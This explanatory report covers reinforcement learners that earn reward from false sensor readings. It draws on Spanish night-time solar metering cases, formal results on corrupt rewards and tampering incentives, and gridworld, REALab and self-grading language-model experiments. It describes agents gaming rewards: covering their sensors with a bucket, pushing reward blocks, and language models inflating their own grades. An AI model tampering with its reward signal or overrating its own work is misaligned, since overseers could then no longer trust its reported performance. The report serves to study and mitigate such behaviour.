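# Reinforcement learners that profit from physically impossible sensor readings

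## How a learner can be paid for something that did not happen

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns by trial and error to choose the actions that earn it the most reward, which is a number. The rules of a board game determine that number, but in a power market, a factory or a car, a computer has to calculate it from the readings of meters, sensors and clocks. These instruments drift, their settings slip, and people forge their output, so the program can collect reward for an event that never happened.

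Suppose an electricity market pays solar producers for every kilowatt-hour their meters report. At midnight the panels generate nothing, but one meter, because of a fault or a forgery, reports 5 kilowatt-hours for the hour, and the market pays for them.

A similar case came up in Spain, where El Mundo (2010) reported that between November 2009 and January 2010 plants on the solar tariff had fed 4,500 megawatt-hours into the grid between midnight and 7 a.m., and another 1,500 between 7 and 11 p.m. At a premium of €436 per megawatt-hour, that came to about €2.6 million. The newspaper suspected diesel generators, and an unnamed official told one of its columnists about a shed that hid one. According to Renewable Energy Magazine's *Spain’s National Energy Commission finds no evidence of “night-time PV fraud”*, the regulator instead found meters with clocks so badly set that they logged midday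 output as midnight output, wind farms on the solar register, plants whose readings covered periods too long to separate day from night, and rounding errors. The following January, El Mundo's *Condenadas sin juicio* (2011) conceded that nobody had proved the generator story.

The Spanish case shows how ordinary the conditions for this problem are, although no learning program was involved. Payment depended on what was recorded, and once the record was wrong, the regulator could not name any company as having cheated.

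### From the state of the world to the reward

Suppose a reinforcement learner, also called an agent, controls such a plant. Every hour it receives an observation, which consists of the meter reading, the price and the charge in the battery. It then picks an action, such as selling or storing. The plant and the market move to a new state, and the learner receives a reward, here the payment in euros. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action from an observation. Training repeats this loop many times and adjusts the policy so that actions that led to high reward become more likely. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) sets out the standard formulation, in which the aim is to maximize the expected sum of rewards over all the steps.

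That description skips over where the reward gets its value. Engineers who work on computer-controlled equipment keep the steps apart. Bulusu (2025), in *SoK*, a review of how such systems fail, writes the measurement as

y = h(x, v)

where x is the true state of the equipment, v is whatever disturbs the instrument, and y is the reading. A payment that depends on the reading then has the form r = R(y). For the midnight meter, x is zero output, v is a fault in the electronics, y is 5 kilowatt-hours, and at the Spanish premium r is €2.18. That is the observed reward. The true reward, the one the market's designers would have given had they known x, is nothing.

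Training uses only the values of r, and the true state can affect them only through the reading. A genuine 5 kilowatt-hours at noon and a spurious 5 at midnight therefore earn the learner the same reward. If the spurious readings require giving up less reward elsewhere, perhaps because they leave the battery free for other trades, the policy will drift towards them. This can happen whenever the designer has not included a term that makes a true reading worth more than a false one of the same size, even if the learner has no intention to cheat and no understanding of what a kilowatt-hour is.

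A learner often needs accurate readings to act well. Everitt and colleagues point out that when the learner and the reward calculation share the same observation, corrupting it also destroys information the learner may need later. This discourages corruption, but not when the two rely on separate instruments. A solar plant, for example, can easily be set up so that a billing meter determines the payment while weather forecasts and a battery gauge guide the operation. The learner can then operate the plant just as well when the billing reading is false.

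The learner cannot work out from its rewards alone that the midnight ones are wrong. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) imagines a house robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then shows the maximum. A person can easily see that the shower reward is false. But the robot has only the reward values, which fit equally well with the shower reward being genuine and the reward for, say, baking cakes being false. The paper develops this problem into a formal model of corrupt reward.

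### Exploiting, tampering and being misled

Writers on false readings often run together three situations that call for different responses.

In one case, the learner exploits a false reading that it did not cause. The meter was already faulty, and the learner only discovered that selling at midnight was profitable.

A learner can also tamper, making the reading false through its own actions. Everitt and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver, uses it to appear to be at its destination, and stops driving. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) gives the example of an office-cleaning robot that earns reward for seeing no mess, so it closes its eyes.

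The border between exploiting and tampering is not always sharp. The robot in the shower did not design its bad wiring, but the reading is false only because the robot is standing under the water. A workable test is whether the reading would have been false had the learner done nothing. The midnight meter's reading would have been false anyway, so a learner that gains reward from it is exploiting. The robot caused its false reading by stepping into the shower, so it is tampering, even if unintentionally. Everitt and colleagues' definition, in the 2019 paper, also requires that the learner push the relation between the relevant facts and the reading outside the range the designer intended. Turning a camera to look elsewhere would therefore not count as tampering, even though it changes what the camera shows.

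Finally, a false reading can simply mislead the learner and make it perform worse. Most of the classic sensor attacks in Bulusu's review work this way. Counterfeit GPS signals send a navigation system off course. A single acoustic tone makes a drone's gyroscope resonate and register rotation that isn't happening, and the controller destabilises the aircraft by responding to it.

A misled learner loses reward, so further training works against the failure. But when a learner exploits or tampers, the false reading raises its reward, and further training makes the behaviour more frequent. From here on, this report therefore focuses on exploiting and tampering, and discusses misled controllers only for comparison.

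False data injection is the power industry's term for deliberately inserting forged measurements into a control or settlement system. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011) introduced it in *False data injection attacks against state estimation in electric power grids*, for attacks on the calculation by which grid operators infer the condition of the network from meter readings and a model of it. They showed that forged measurements could get past the methods operators already had for spotting bad ones. Such forgeries mislead the operator, and in a market they can also make somebody money. Ou, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SolarChain*, a simulated solar market, note that injected data can create fictitious supply and fictitious rewards. One inflated generation report might leave a grid controller short of power while earning money for a learner paid per reported kilowatt-hour. Whether a learner is misled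 by a false reading or exploits it depends on where the reading enters its reward.

### What makes a reading physically impossible

"Impossible" has to mean something that a computer can test. There are three main kinds of test.

A bound limits a single value. For a solar panel, Ou and colleagues calculate the largest possible output as

P_max = A η G [1 − β(T − T_ref)]

with A the panel's area, η its efficiency, G the sunlight reaching it in watts per square metre, and the bracket a correction for the panel's temperature T. Twenty square metres at 20% efficiency under 800 watts per square metre can deliver 3.2 kilowatts at the reference temperature, so a reading of 5 kilowatts is impossible. At midnight G is zero, and so is the bound.

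The bound is of little use unless it varies with conditions. *Guidelines on Quality Control Procedures for Data from Automatic Weather Stations* (Zahumenský, 2004), a proposal to an expert team of the World Meteorological Organization, suggests a fixed acceptable range for solar radiation of 0 to 1,600 watts per square metre. That range catches gross errors but would accept a reading of 900 at midnight.

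A balance check compares several values, because what flows in must flow out or stay inside. If the panels deliver 5 kilowatts, the house draws 1 and the battery is idle, the export meter should show 4, so a reading of 6 breaks the balance. Looser checks test whether related instruments agree. One example on Zahumenský's list is a sunshine recorder that registers sun while the radiation sensor shows zero. His rule is to mark both values as suspect, since one of them must be wrong but it isn't clear which.

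The remaining test limits the rate of change. A battery on a 5-kilowatt charger can gain at most 1.25 kilowatt-hours in a quarter of an hour, so a gauge that jumps from 2 to 8 kilowatt-hours in that time is wrong, even though both values are possible. Weather stations use the same idea with softer limits. Zahumenský would flag an air temperature that differs by more than 3 °C from the value a minute earlier, but he warns that a correct reading may trip the rule in extreme weather. A reading that breaks his rule is therefore only improbable, while one that breaks the battery limit is impossible, provided the charger's rating is right and the battery can't be charged any other way.

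None of these tests establishes that a reading is true. If the panels in the example really produce 1 kilowatt and the meter reports 3, the reading falls under the 3.2-kilowatt bound even though two-thirds of the reported power was never produced. Ou and colleagues write that "physical plausibility is not authenticity". An industry expert made the same point to El Mundo about the Spanish plants, saying that anyone willing to sell generator power as solar at night could also be doing it by day, when it would be almost impossible to check.

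An impossible reading can also describe energy that was generated. The Spanish meters that logged noon as midnight recorded real solar output at an impossible hour. An impossible reading proves that something in the record is wrong, but it takes further investigation to find out whether the error is in the amount, the time, or the label on the plant. A learner that profits from a wrong timestamp may be selling real energy at the wrong hour's price, whereas if the amount was made up, it is being paid for energy that was never generated.

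### The boat race and the badly chosen goal

Exploiting and tampering are both forms of reward hacking, in which a learner gets high observed reward without doing what the designer wanted. The best-known case comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), which describes an agent the company trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It scored on average 20 percent more than human players without finishing the race.

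The boat really did hit its targets, and the game counted them correctly. The mistake was in the choice of goal, because OpenAI had assumed that points would reflect progress around the course. With the midnight meter, the goal of rewarding solar generation may be entirely sensible, and the failure lies between the state of the panels and the number on the display. A better sensor could fix the meter completely but would not change the boat's behavior. Similarly, a check for physically impossible readings would flag solar output in the dark but not the boat's laps of the lagoon, which are all possible under the game's rules.

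Theorists disagree about whether to separate tampering with a reward from "gaming" a badly specified one. The 2017 paper by Everitt and colleagues treats the boat race, the robot in the shower and an agent that seizes control of its own reward as one problem, because observed and true reward differ in each case. The 2019 paper treats tampering and gaming separately. The single category is convenient for proving what a learner can infer from its rewards, but someone deciding whether to repair a meter or rewrite a payment rule needs the distinction.

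Human traders have also profited from selling energy they could not produce. From January 2022 to March 2023, a Spanish company, Gesternova, sold solar energy for night hours on the day-ahead electricity market, from plants with no storage, then bought most of it back on later markets before delivery was due. CNMC's *Resolución del procedimiento sancionador incoado a Gesternova S.A* (2024), the decision of Spain's competition and markets regulator, put the gain at €6.237 million and imposed a fine of €6 million, the legal maximum for that class of offence. The company replied that it had broken no market rule. It made the money because the market accepted offers that nobody could fulfil, not because an instrument gave a false reading.

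### What different kinds of evidence can show

Mathematical proofs can establish what any learner could achieve under stated assumptions about how readings fail, but not how often real instruments fail that way.

In a simulation, researchers know the true state, so they can count every unit of invalid energy a policy relies on. They can also change one part of the reward at a time. This let Ou, Xu and Zhang (2026) show in *SolarChain-Eval* that trained agents backed more invalid solar generation once the reward no longer penalised it. But whoever builds the simulator also decides which false readings it contains and how easy they are to use.

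Records of agents doing practical work, such as coding programs that report speeds beyond the hardware's limits, can reveal exploits that nobody planted. They are poor evidence of how often exploits occur, because striking cases are the most likely to be written up. Evidence from markets and deployed controllers shows whether real money and equipment depend on readings that can be false. In the Spanish cases, though, the suspects were companies, and the lack of a record of the true state, which makes an exploit possible, also makes it hard to prove afterwards. Tests of physical checks measure how many false readings a rule catches and how many genuine ones it rejects, but the results hold only for the kinds of forgery and fault that the testers included.

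## What theory proves about learners with unreliable reward signals

In the 2017 paper that introduced the robot in the shower, Everitt and colleagues worked out how well a learner can do when some of its observed rewards are wrong. If the rewards can be wrong in any way, no learner can be sure of doing well. If only a few states give false rewards, the outcome depends on what else the learner can observe and on whether it always seeks the highest observed reward.

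### A model of corrupt reward

The starting point is the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of a reinforcement learning problem. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that an action taken in one state leads to another, and a reward for every state, here a number from 0 to 1. The 2017 paper adds a corruption function C, which converts the true reward of a state s into the reward the learner observes there:

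R_observed(s) = C_s(R_true(s))

C changes nothing in most of the house, but in the shower it turns every true reward into 1. If showering is worth 0 to the robot's owner and baking cakes is worth 0.8, the robot observes a reward of 1 in the shower and 0.8 in the kitchen.

C covers both the instrument and the rule that assigns reward. Two simplifications in the model are that the learner always knows which state it is in, even where the reward is false, and that C never changes. The learner can therefore enter a state where readings are false, but it can't make them false in other states.

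Regret measures the learner's performance. It is the true reward that the best policy for the learner's world would have collected, minus the true reward the learner collected. If a robot spends 100 steps in the shower and earns no true reward, when it could have earned 80 by baking, its regret is 80, however high its observed reward. Since the learner doesn't know in advance which world it is in, the theorems concern its worst-case regret over a class of possible worlds.

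### Why more of the same data does not help

Everitt and colleagues prove that if the designer can't rule out any form of the true rewards or the corruption function, every policy has a worst-case regret at least half that of the worst possible policy. They call this a no-free-lunch theorem.

The proof pairs each world with a mirror image in which every true reward r becomes 1 − r. The corruption function changes to match, so the learner observes the same rewards in both worlds. In the robot's case, the shower is truly worth 0 and the kitchen 0.8 in one world, while in the mirror image they are worth 1 and 0.2. The robot observes 1 for the shower and 0.8 for the kitchen in both worlds, so it behaves the same way in both.

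If the robot stays in the kitchen for 100 steps, it has no regret in the original world. In the mirror world it earns 20 when it could have earned 100 in the shower, a regret of 80. If it stays in the shower, the regrets are reversed, and if it splits its time evenly, it has a regret of 40 in each world. Whatever the robot does, its regrets in the two worlds add up to 80, so at least one of them must be 40 or more.

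The paper describes this result as unsurprising, because a class that allows every kind of corruption includes worlds where readings have no connection with the truth. But the result does show that collecting more rewards of the same kind can't solve the problem. Something from outside the reward signal has to exclude the mirror world, as a physical bound excludes the world in which solar panels really generate power at midnight.

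### Two false rewards among many true ones

Everitt and colleagues limit the number of states with false rewards. Some states may be safe, meaning that the designers have made sure their rewards are right, perhaps because the robot is back in the laboratory. The others are risky, and at most q of them are corrupt. The researchers reject the obvious assumption that readings are never far off because it fails in the cases that prompted their work, such as the shower, where the reading is the maximum but the true reward is zero.

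They also make the problem easy in other ways. The learner can reach any state from any other and stay there, and good states are common. At least half the risky states have a true reward of 0.5 or more, at least nine-tenths have 0.1 or more, and so on.

Even then, the learner's average regret per step approaches 1 − 1/n in some worlds with just two corrupt states, where n is the number of risky states. With 1,000 risky states, that limit is 0.999 out of a maximum of 1.

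In a simple example, a learner can move in one step to any of ten states, which show rewards of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. An ordinary learner explores, finds the state that shows 1, and stays there. But two of the readings may be false, with the values for the highest and lowest states swapped. The learner then receives a true reward of 0.1 on every step, 0.9 less than it would get in the state that shows 0.1.

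The theorem also covers a learner designed to correct for corruption. This learner assigns a probability to every possible world and updates those probabilities as it observes rewards. It treats each observed reward as evidence about the true reward, and goes to the state where the expected true reward is highest. Suppose its initial probabilities imply that perfect scores are probably corrupt, so after visiting all ten states it settles on the one that shows 0.9. In one possible world, that state's true reward is 0.1, and the state that shows 0.1 has a true reward of 1. The learner observes the same ten numbers in that world, makes the same choice, and again loses 0.9 per step. Other initial probabilities would lead it to another state, but for nearly any set of them there is a world in which its choice is the worst available.

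The correcting learner fails because it gets no information about which readings are corrupt. It learns the reward for showering only while it is in the shower, so nothing can contradict the false value.

This result is strong for guarantees but much weaker for typical performance, because in the proof the bad world is chosen after the learner has settled on a state. If the possible worlds occur with the probabilities the correcting learner started from, no other policy does better on average. An engineer who knows that a certain meter fails high far more often than low could still gain by building that knowledge into the learner. But the theorem shows that a mistake about such probabilities can make the learner lose nearly everything.

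Some newer theorems are more encouraging, but they assume corruption that is easier to handle. In *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (2025), chance determines whether each reward sample is genuine or may come from an adversary. The learner keeps getting genuine samples from every state it visits and can weigh them against the forged ones. The shower never gives a genuine sample, because it affects the sensor the same way every time.

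*Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses* (2026) summarises another line of work, in which the adversary has a fixed total budget for corrupting rewards and state transitions. A meter that is wrong every night would eventually exhaust any fixed budget, and if the budget has to grow with the number of nights, a loss bound that includes it guarantees little. One of the bounds in that literature compares the learner with the best policy for the corrupted model, so selling imaginary power at midnight could count as good performance.

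### Learning about a state from somewhere else

Everitt and colleagues propose letting the learner find out about a state without being in it. For example, the robot could ask someone in the kitchen what showering is worth. In their formal version, called decoupled feedback, the learner receives a reading of a randomly chosen state's reward, or a blank if it can't observe that state from its current state. A corrupt state can now falsify any reading the learner takes there, whichever state the reading is about. As before, at most q states are corrupt.

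In the paper's example, there are two states, each with a true reward of 0 or 1, and at most one is assumed to be corrupt. The learner can read both rewards from either state, and each time it reads 0 for the first state and 1 for the second. If either true reward were different, both states would be giving false readings, which the assumption rules out, so the learner can conclude that the rewards are 0 and 1.

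An ordinary learner in the same world reads 0 in the first state and 1 in the second. The true rewards might be 0 and 1. They might also be 0 and 0, if the second state is corrupt, or 1 and 1, if the first is. The learner can exclude only 1 and 0, which would require both states to be corrupt.

Two viewpoints are enough in this example because they agree. If the reading from the kitchen gave showering a reward of 0 and the reading from the shower gave it 1, the learner would know that one of the places was corrupt but not which, and it would need a third viewpoint to break the tie. The general theorem is that a learner can recover every true reward if it can observe each state either from a safe state or from more than 2q states. In the second case, at most q of the readings can be wrong, so the correct ones form a majority.

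Under this condition the correcting learner's average regret falls to zero over time. Its reasoning is the same as when it failed, but it now has data that can expose a false reading. The theorem also guarantees that a learner can find the true rewards in a finite expected number of steps. For a five-by-five grid with five actions, the proof's bound is about 8 × 10^16 steps. This bound is very loose because it relies on a crude estimate of how long a random walk takes to reach each square.

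Ordinary reinforcement learning can meet the condition only if nothing is corrupt, because the learner observes each state's reward only from that state. Careful human evaluations can meet it if the robot receives them in the laboratory, and so can stories about how people behave, which a robot could hear almost anywhere. It is less certain that learners can meet it by inferring rewards from watching a person act. A person's actions mostly reveal the value of nearby states, so if the robot misperceives people in one place, all its evidence about that place's value could come from there.

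Counting corrupt states makes sense for a sensor that fails in particular places, but less sense for a mistaken adviser. An adviser with a wrong idea about showers will give the same wrong answer in every room, so a majority vote would confirm the error.

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020) uses decoupling to train learners that might corrupt their own feedback. At each step, the learner draws two actions independently from its policy. It receives feedback on one and carries out the other, and the feedback arrives before the action takes effect. In ordinary training, an action that inflates the feedback is reinforced by it. With two independent draws, the inflated feedback applies to the separately drawn action, so tampering has no special advantage.

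### The same count in control engineering

The number 2q also appears in research on sensor attacks that involves no rewards at all. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, considered equipment whose state x changes by a known linear rule, and whose sensors produce the readings y:

x(t+1) = A x(t)

y(t) = H x(t) + e(t)

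Here A describes how the equipment behaves, and H (written C in the paper) describes what the sensors measure. The error e is zero for unattacked sensors and can take any value for attacked ones. The attacker controls at most q sensors, which stay the same throughout, and the operator doesn't know which ones they are.

The operator can work out the true state if and only if any two different starting states would eventually produce different readings on more than 2q sensors. Suppose two states differ on only 2q sensors. The attacker can take over q of these and make them report what the second state would produce, while the other q correctly report the first. The operator then sees two equally large groups that disagree and can't tell which one the attacker controls.

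No system can correct for attacks on half or more of its sensors, but nearly every linear system can correct for attacks on fewer than half. With five or six sensors, such a system can correct for attacks on up to two. A solar plant with a single billing meter can't correct for an attack on that meter.

Both results rest on the fact that it takes at least q + 1 honest sources to outvote q false ones. In Fawzi and colleagues' result the sources are instruments, and in the decoupled learner's they are places from which it can take a reading. The learner's sources must all report the reward of the same state. The engineers' sensors can measure different quantities, such as temperature and pressure, because a known rule for how the equipment changes connects them. Knowing that rule is a demanding requirement, which the reinforcement learner doesn't have, but it gives the engineers an exact condition.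 Everitt and colleagues prove only that more than 2q views are enough, and mention that a learner could manage with somewhat fewer by identifying corrupt states one at a time and ignoring them.

The most reliable method for correcting attacked sensor readings looks for the smallest set of attacked sensors that could explain them, but that search is intractable in general. Fawzi and colleagues offer a faster calculation that minimises the total size of the discrepancies instead. It can never correct more attacks than the exhaustive search and may correct fewer. They also note that physical knowledge, such as the fact that a quantity can't be negative, could narrow down the possible states, but they don't pursue this.

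A designer could connect the two problems by calculating the reward from the recovered state instead of the raw readings. A forged meter value would then earn the learner nothing, as long as fewer than half of the sensors were attacked.

### Settling for a good reward

Often the learner has no second source to consult. For such cases, Everitt and colleagues adapt quantilisation, an idea proposed by Jessica Taylor. The learner explores until it has visited every state, lists those whose observed reward is above some threshold, picks one at random and stays there. A quantilising robot would find many ways to earn a high reward and choose among them at random, so it would be unlikely to end up in the shower.

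Take 1,000 states of which at most one, or 0.1%, is corrupt. The paper's formula for the best threshold is 1 − √(q/n), where n is now the total number of states, and this gives about 0.968. Since good states are common by assumption, about 32 of them will show at least that much. The chance of picking the corrupt one is therefore at most about 1 in 32, or 3.2%, and any other choice earns at least 0.968 per step. The average true reward is at least 0.968 × 0.968, or 0.94, so the regret is at most about 0.06. In general:

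average regret ≤ 1 − (1 − √(q/n))²

With two corrupt states in 1,000, the bound is 0.09, whereas a learner that chooses the single state that looks best can lose 0.999. The bound rises fairly quickly as the share of corrupt states grows, reaching 0.19 at 1% and 0.53 at 10%.

Choosing at random helps because false readings are often the highest ones, and a maximising learner goes where readings are highest. It would achieve nothing if corrupt states were scattered at random. Adding some random actions to an ordinary learner doesn't have the same effect. If many actions lead to the corrupt state and only one leads to a good state, random actions will mostly lead to the corrupt one.

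The simple version assumes that the learner can keep earning by staying put. A battery controller can't do that because it has to buy, store and sell in turn, so it would have to choose at random among whole policies. But a hundred different trading schedules may all get most of their income from the same false midnight reading, and choosing among them at random would then offer no protection. The paper's general version therefore requires policies whose rewards come from separate groups of states. It also requires the learner to estimate the value of every possible policy, and the paper describes it as unsuitable for practical use.

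They tested the simple idea on a five-by-five grid. One tile showed a reward of 1 but was truly worth 0. One, two or four goal tiles were truly worth 0.9, and the empty tiles 0.1. They compared the quantilising learner with Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-run value of each action, and with a "softmax" variant. The Q-learner took a random action 10% of the time. The softmax variant chose actions with higher estimates more often, but didn't always choose the highest. Each learner had 100 runs of a million steps. The table gives the average observed reward, then the average true reward.

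| Learner | One goal tile | Two goal tiles | Four goal tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.92 / 0.01 | 0.92 / 0.03 | 0.92 / 0.01 |
| Softmax Q-learning | 0.67 / 0.03 | 0.67 / 0.07 | 0.66 / 0.11 |
| Quantilising, threshold 0.2 | 0.84 / 0.38 | 0.93 / 0.59 | 0.92 / 0.74 |
| Quantilising, threshold 0.5 | 0.94 / 0.13 | 0.93 / 0.62 | 0.93 / 0.67 |
| Quantilising, threshold 0.8 | 0.98 / 0.05 | 0.94 / 0.50 | 0.92 / 0.77 |

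Q-learning found the corrupt tile and stayed on it, earning less true reward than it would have by standing on an empty tile. The quantilising learner received about the same observed reward as Q-learning, so anyone monitoring only observed reward would have had no reason to prefer the quantilising learner.

A learner that chose evenly among the tiles above its threshold would average a true reward of 0.45 with one goal tile, 0.6 with two and 0.72 with four. The actual results are close to this with two and four goal tiles but worse with one, where the true reward was only 0.05 at a threshold of 0.8, which the formula recommends for this grid. All three thresholds lie between the value of an empty tile and that of a goal tile, so they should select the same tiles, and the method's definition doesn't explain why their results differ. The theorem assumes that good states are common, but most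 of this grid is empty, so its guarantee doesn't apply here.

Results also varied widely around these averages. With two or four goal tiles, the standard deviation was between 0.32 and 0.45, because in each run the learner settled on either a good tile or the corrupt one. An operator with only one plant could lose everything in a single unlucky run.

### When altering a reading pays

The 2017 model fits exploiting better than tampering because its corruption function never changes. The 2017 paper lists corruption that the learner can influence among its open questions. Everitt and colleagues address it in their 2019 paper with causal influence diagrams, which draw a decision problem as a network. Squares stand for the learner's decisions, diamonds for its rewards and circles for everything else, and an arrow means one thing may directly affect another.

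A learner has an incentive to alter something only if it can and doing so would raise its reward. In the diagram, that thing must lie on a path of arrows from a decision to a reward. For a solar plant, the path the designer wants runs from the learner's action to the battery, then to the power delivered, the meter reading and the payment. If the learner can also change the meter's calibration, a second path runs from the action through the calibration to the reading and the payment, so tampering may raise the learner's reward.

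If the diagram has no such path, there is no incentive to tamper. Finding a path doesn't prove that there is an incentive, because an arrow shows only that an effect is possible.

The paper illustrates the problem with a grid in which a learner earns reward for the diamonds it sees in a goal area. The learner can add a fake diamond to its view by visiting a certain tile, and the fake diamond then moves with it like a picture taped to a camera lens. It gets the highest observed reward by covering its whole view with fake diamonds and then going to the goal area.

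Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, give conditions that guarantee tampering is the best policy. One action must be available in every state and always produce the maximum reading, and honest work must always earn less. If the maximum is 1 and honest work earns at most 0.8, each honest step earns at least 0.2 less than tampering would. No later reward can make up the difference, because tampering will still be available later. The proof is short, but its assumptions are strong, since few real learners can set their reading to the maximum at any time without penalty.

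Africa and Ting trained two small language models that graded their own work. When a model's own grade was its reward, the average reward on a summarising task rose to about 0.95 while accuracy stayed near 0.05. With an external grade as the reward, accuracy was about 0.2. In a third condition, the models graded themselves but the grade didn't affect the reward, which removed the incentive to inflate it. They still overrated their summaries by about 0.55, compared with 0.92 when the grade was the reward.

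The 2019 paper describes two ways to remove the incentive to alter the inputs to a reward function. One is to base the reward on the learner's entire history of actions and observations instead of the latest reading. If some fixed policy reliably completes the task, there is a reward function that gives reward only as long as the learner has followed that policy, so a learner that departs from it to fake diamonds gets none. This proves that such a function exists but doesn't help much in building one, because a designer who already knew the right policy could simply program it.

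The other approach, which the paper credits to Bill Hibbard, is to calculate the reward from the learner's beliefs about the world. A learner that also observes the clock and the weather might conclude that its panels are producing nothing, even though the meter shows 5 kilowatt-hours. It would then get no reward for the reading. This works only if the reward function interprets the beliefs correctly and some observations reveal what is happening. If the learner's model only has to predict what a faulty meter will show next, nothing in its training leads it to represent the power actually generated.

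Belief-based rewards raise another problem, because the learner's model of the world changes as it learns. A learner that anticipates these changes when planning may have an incentive to keep its present model, since a new one could lead it to pursue something else. Everitt and colleagues show that this incentive disappears if the learner plans as though its present model will make all its future decisions. They propose a similar remedy for a learner that can rewrite its reward function, which is to judge future plans by the current one. That would protect a payment formula from the learner, but not the meter that supplies the formula's inputs.

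Removing a learner's incentive to tamper with its meter does not necessarily stop it from exploiting a meter that was already faulty. Sealing the meter could not prevent this exploitation, but a belief-based reward could prevent both it and tampering.

Interference with someone's observations can also occur without conflicting goals. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) study an assistant that wants exactly what its user wants but knows some things the user doesn't. They prove that the best assistant must sometimes choose an action that shows the user less, even when an otherwise identical action would show more, because the choice itself communicates something. The assistant can also have reason to interfere to find out what the user prefers, but not if the user can tell it directly. A rule against every action that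 makes a reading less informative would therefore sometimes make the assistant less helpful, at least in theory.

### From optimal policies to trained learners

More recent theory suggests that a gap between observed and true reward nearly always creates some opportunity for reward hacking. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates a 2022 result by Skalse and colleagues, who call a pair of reward functions hackable if they rank some two policies in opposite order. If a learner can choose its actions with any probabilities and adjust those probabilities by arbitrarily small amounts, an observed reward that never reverses the true ranking must either rank all policies exactly as the true reward does or rank them all equally. If the learner has only a finite list of policies, a safe but imperfect reward exists, provided the policies differ in enough ways. The 2026 paper adds this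 last condition to the original theorem.

The same paper extends the analysis to learners that plan or train in an inaccurate model of the world, such as a simulator in which solar panels generate power in the dark. When the set of policies is large, such a model almost always ranks at least one pair in the wrong order. Unlike with rewards, keeping the set small does not guarantee safety, but the paper derives a planning horizon within which a looser version of the guarantee holds.

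These theorems prove that a bad pair of policies exists, but not that the loss is large or that training will end at the worse policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) therefore uses feedback to repair a faulty reward only until the policy that is best under the repaired version is at least as good, in true reward, as a trusted reference policy. This is a more modest aim than recovering the true reward everywhere.

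Most of the results above concern the best policy for a given reward, or learners that have unlimited time, can visit every state and always know which state they are in. A solar plant that relied on one of the wrongly set Spanish clocks would not meet that last condition. The theorems also give no estimate of how often a learner trained by ordinary methods discovers a false reading and comes to depend on it. Such a learner might never find the tampering that an optimal policy would use. The opposite can also happen, as an experiment from November 2026 shows.

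In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) trained learners to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in a small simulated maze. The learners also earned reward for relieving three artificial needs that built up over time, and some had a button that reset the needs directly. The needs could contribute at most 0.75 reward in total. On each of the 200 layouts Metoyer checked, some route that solved the maze earned more than that, so the best policy presses the button once or twice and still solves the maze.

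The trained learners, however, solved the maze in only 2 of 80 runs with the button, compared with 71 of 80 without it. They didn't learn to tamper expertly either, since their choice of actions remained close to random. Metoyer calculated that in a simplified version of the maze, a penalty of about 0.035 per press, or less, would be enough to make the best policy give up the button. A penalty of 0.1 was enough to make the trained learners give it up, and every run solved the maze.

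## Experiments in small simulated worlds and markets

Metoyer's maze learners had a button that gave them unearned reward, but they used it poorly. Learners in several other simulations have been much better at exploiting a faulty measurement.

### A square that makes every tomato look watered

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents a set of test problems on grids of at most ten by ten squares. In one of them, the learner waters tomato plants by walking onto their squares. Each plant has a 3% chance of drying out at every step, so an unwatered plant has about a one in 20 chance of still being wet after 100 steps, the maximum length of an episode. The reward at each step is the number of plants that look watered to the learner.

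One square holds a bucket. When the learner steps onto it, the bucket covers its head and every plant looks watered. It collects the maximum reward for as long as it stays there, while the plants dry out. This is tampering, because the reading would have been right if the learner had avoided the bucket.

The researchers trained two standard learners, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps per run. A2C directly adjusts the probability of each action, while Rainbow is a more elaborate form of Q-learning. Both learned to alter their view instead of watering the plants, so they received high observed reward but scored badly on a hidden count of the plants that were really wet.

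Leike and colleagues expected this, because neither method contains anything that could prevent it. They also considered the objection that the test is unfair because the learner, like the robot in the shower, can't tell from its rewards that anything is wrong. A sprinkler that watered every plant at once would earn it the same rewards. They accept that the problem seems impossible to solve from the learner's side, but reply that designers of real systems will make such mistakes too, and that a good method should cope with them. Learning the reward from human judgements might not be enough, because a learned reward function that relies on observations made through the same bucket will also count every plant as watered.

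The experiment can't show how often learners find false readings in practice. The designers put the bucket on a very small grid, where a learner wandering at random soon reaches it, and they discarded the worst-performing quarter of runs to reduce variation in the results. Even in this setup, they needed a good deal of tuning before the learners maximised the visible reward.

### Reward stored in blocks on the floor

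The bucket works only because a line of code specifies its effect. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) instead lets a learner corrupt its reward through ordinary physical contact. The learner moves around a simulated three-dimensional room and collects apples. Its reward exists only as the distance between two blocks, which it can push or throw like any other object.

At each step, software calculates the correct reward and places the offset block at that distance from the base block's original position. The learner then reads the actual distance between the two blocks as its reward. Suppose the correct reward is 1. If the learner pushes the offset block to a distance of 20, it reads 20 only once, because the software puts the block back at the next step. But if it pushes the base block 20 units in the right direction, every reading for the rest of the episode is 20 too high, because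 the software still places the offset block relative to the base block's original position.

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, from the same research group at DeepMind, used this world for its experiments. Small apples are worth 1 each, and a large apple worth 10 lies behind a door that opens when the learner stands on a sensor. Taking the large apple ends the episode, so the best plan is to gather the small ones first. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the reading differed from the correct reward by more than 10 at any point.

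A standard learner that read its reward from the blocks tampered in 78% of episodes. Its average true return, the total value of the apples it collected, was 1.0, compared with 14.8 for a learner that received the correct reward directly. But the standard learner's observed returns were on a scale roughly 300 times that of the other learner's.

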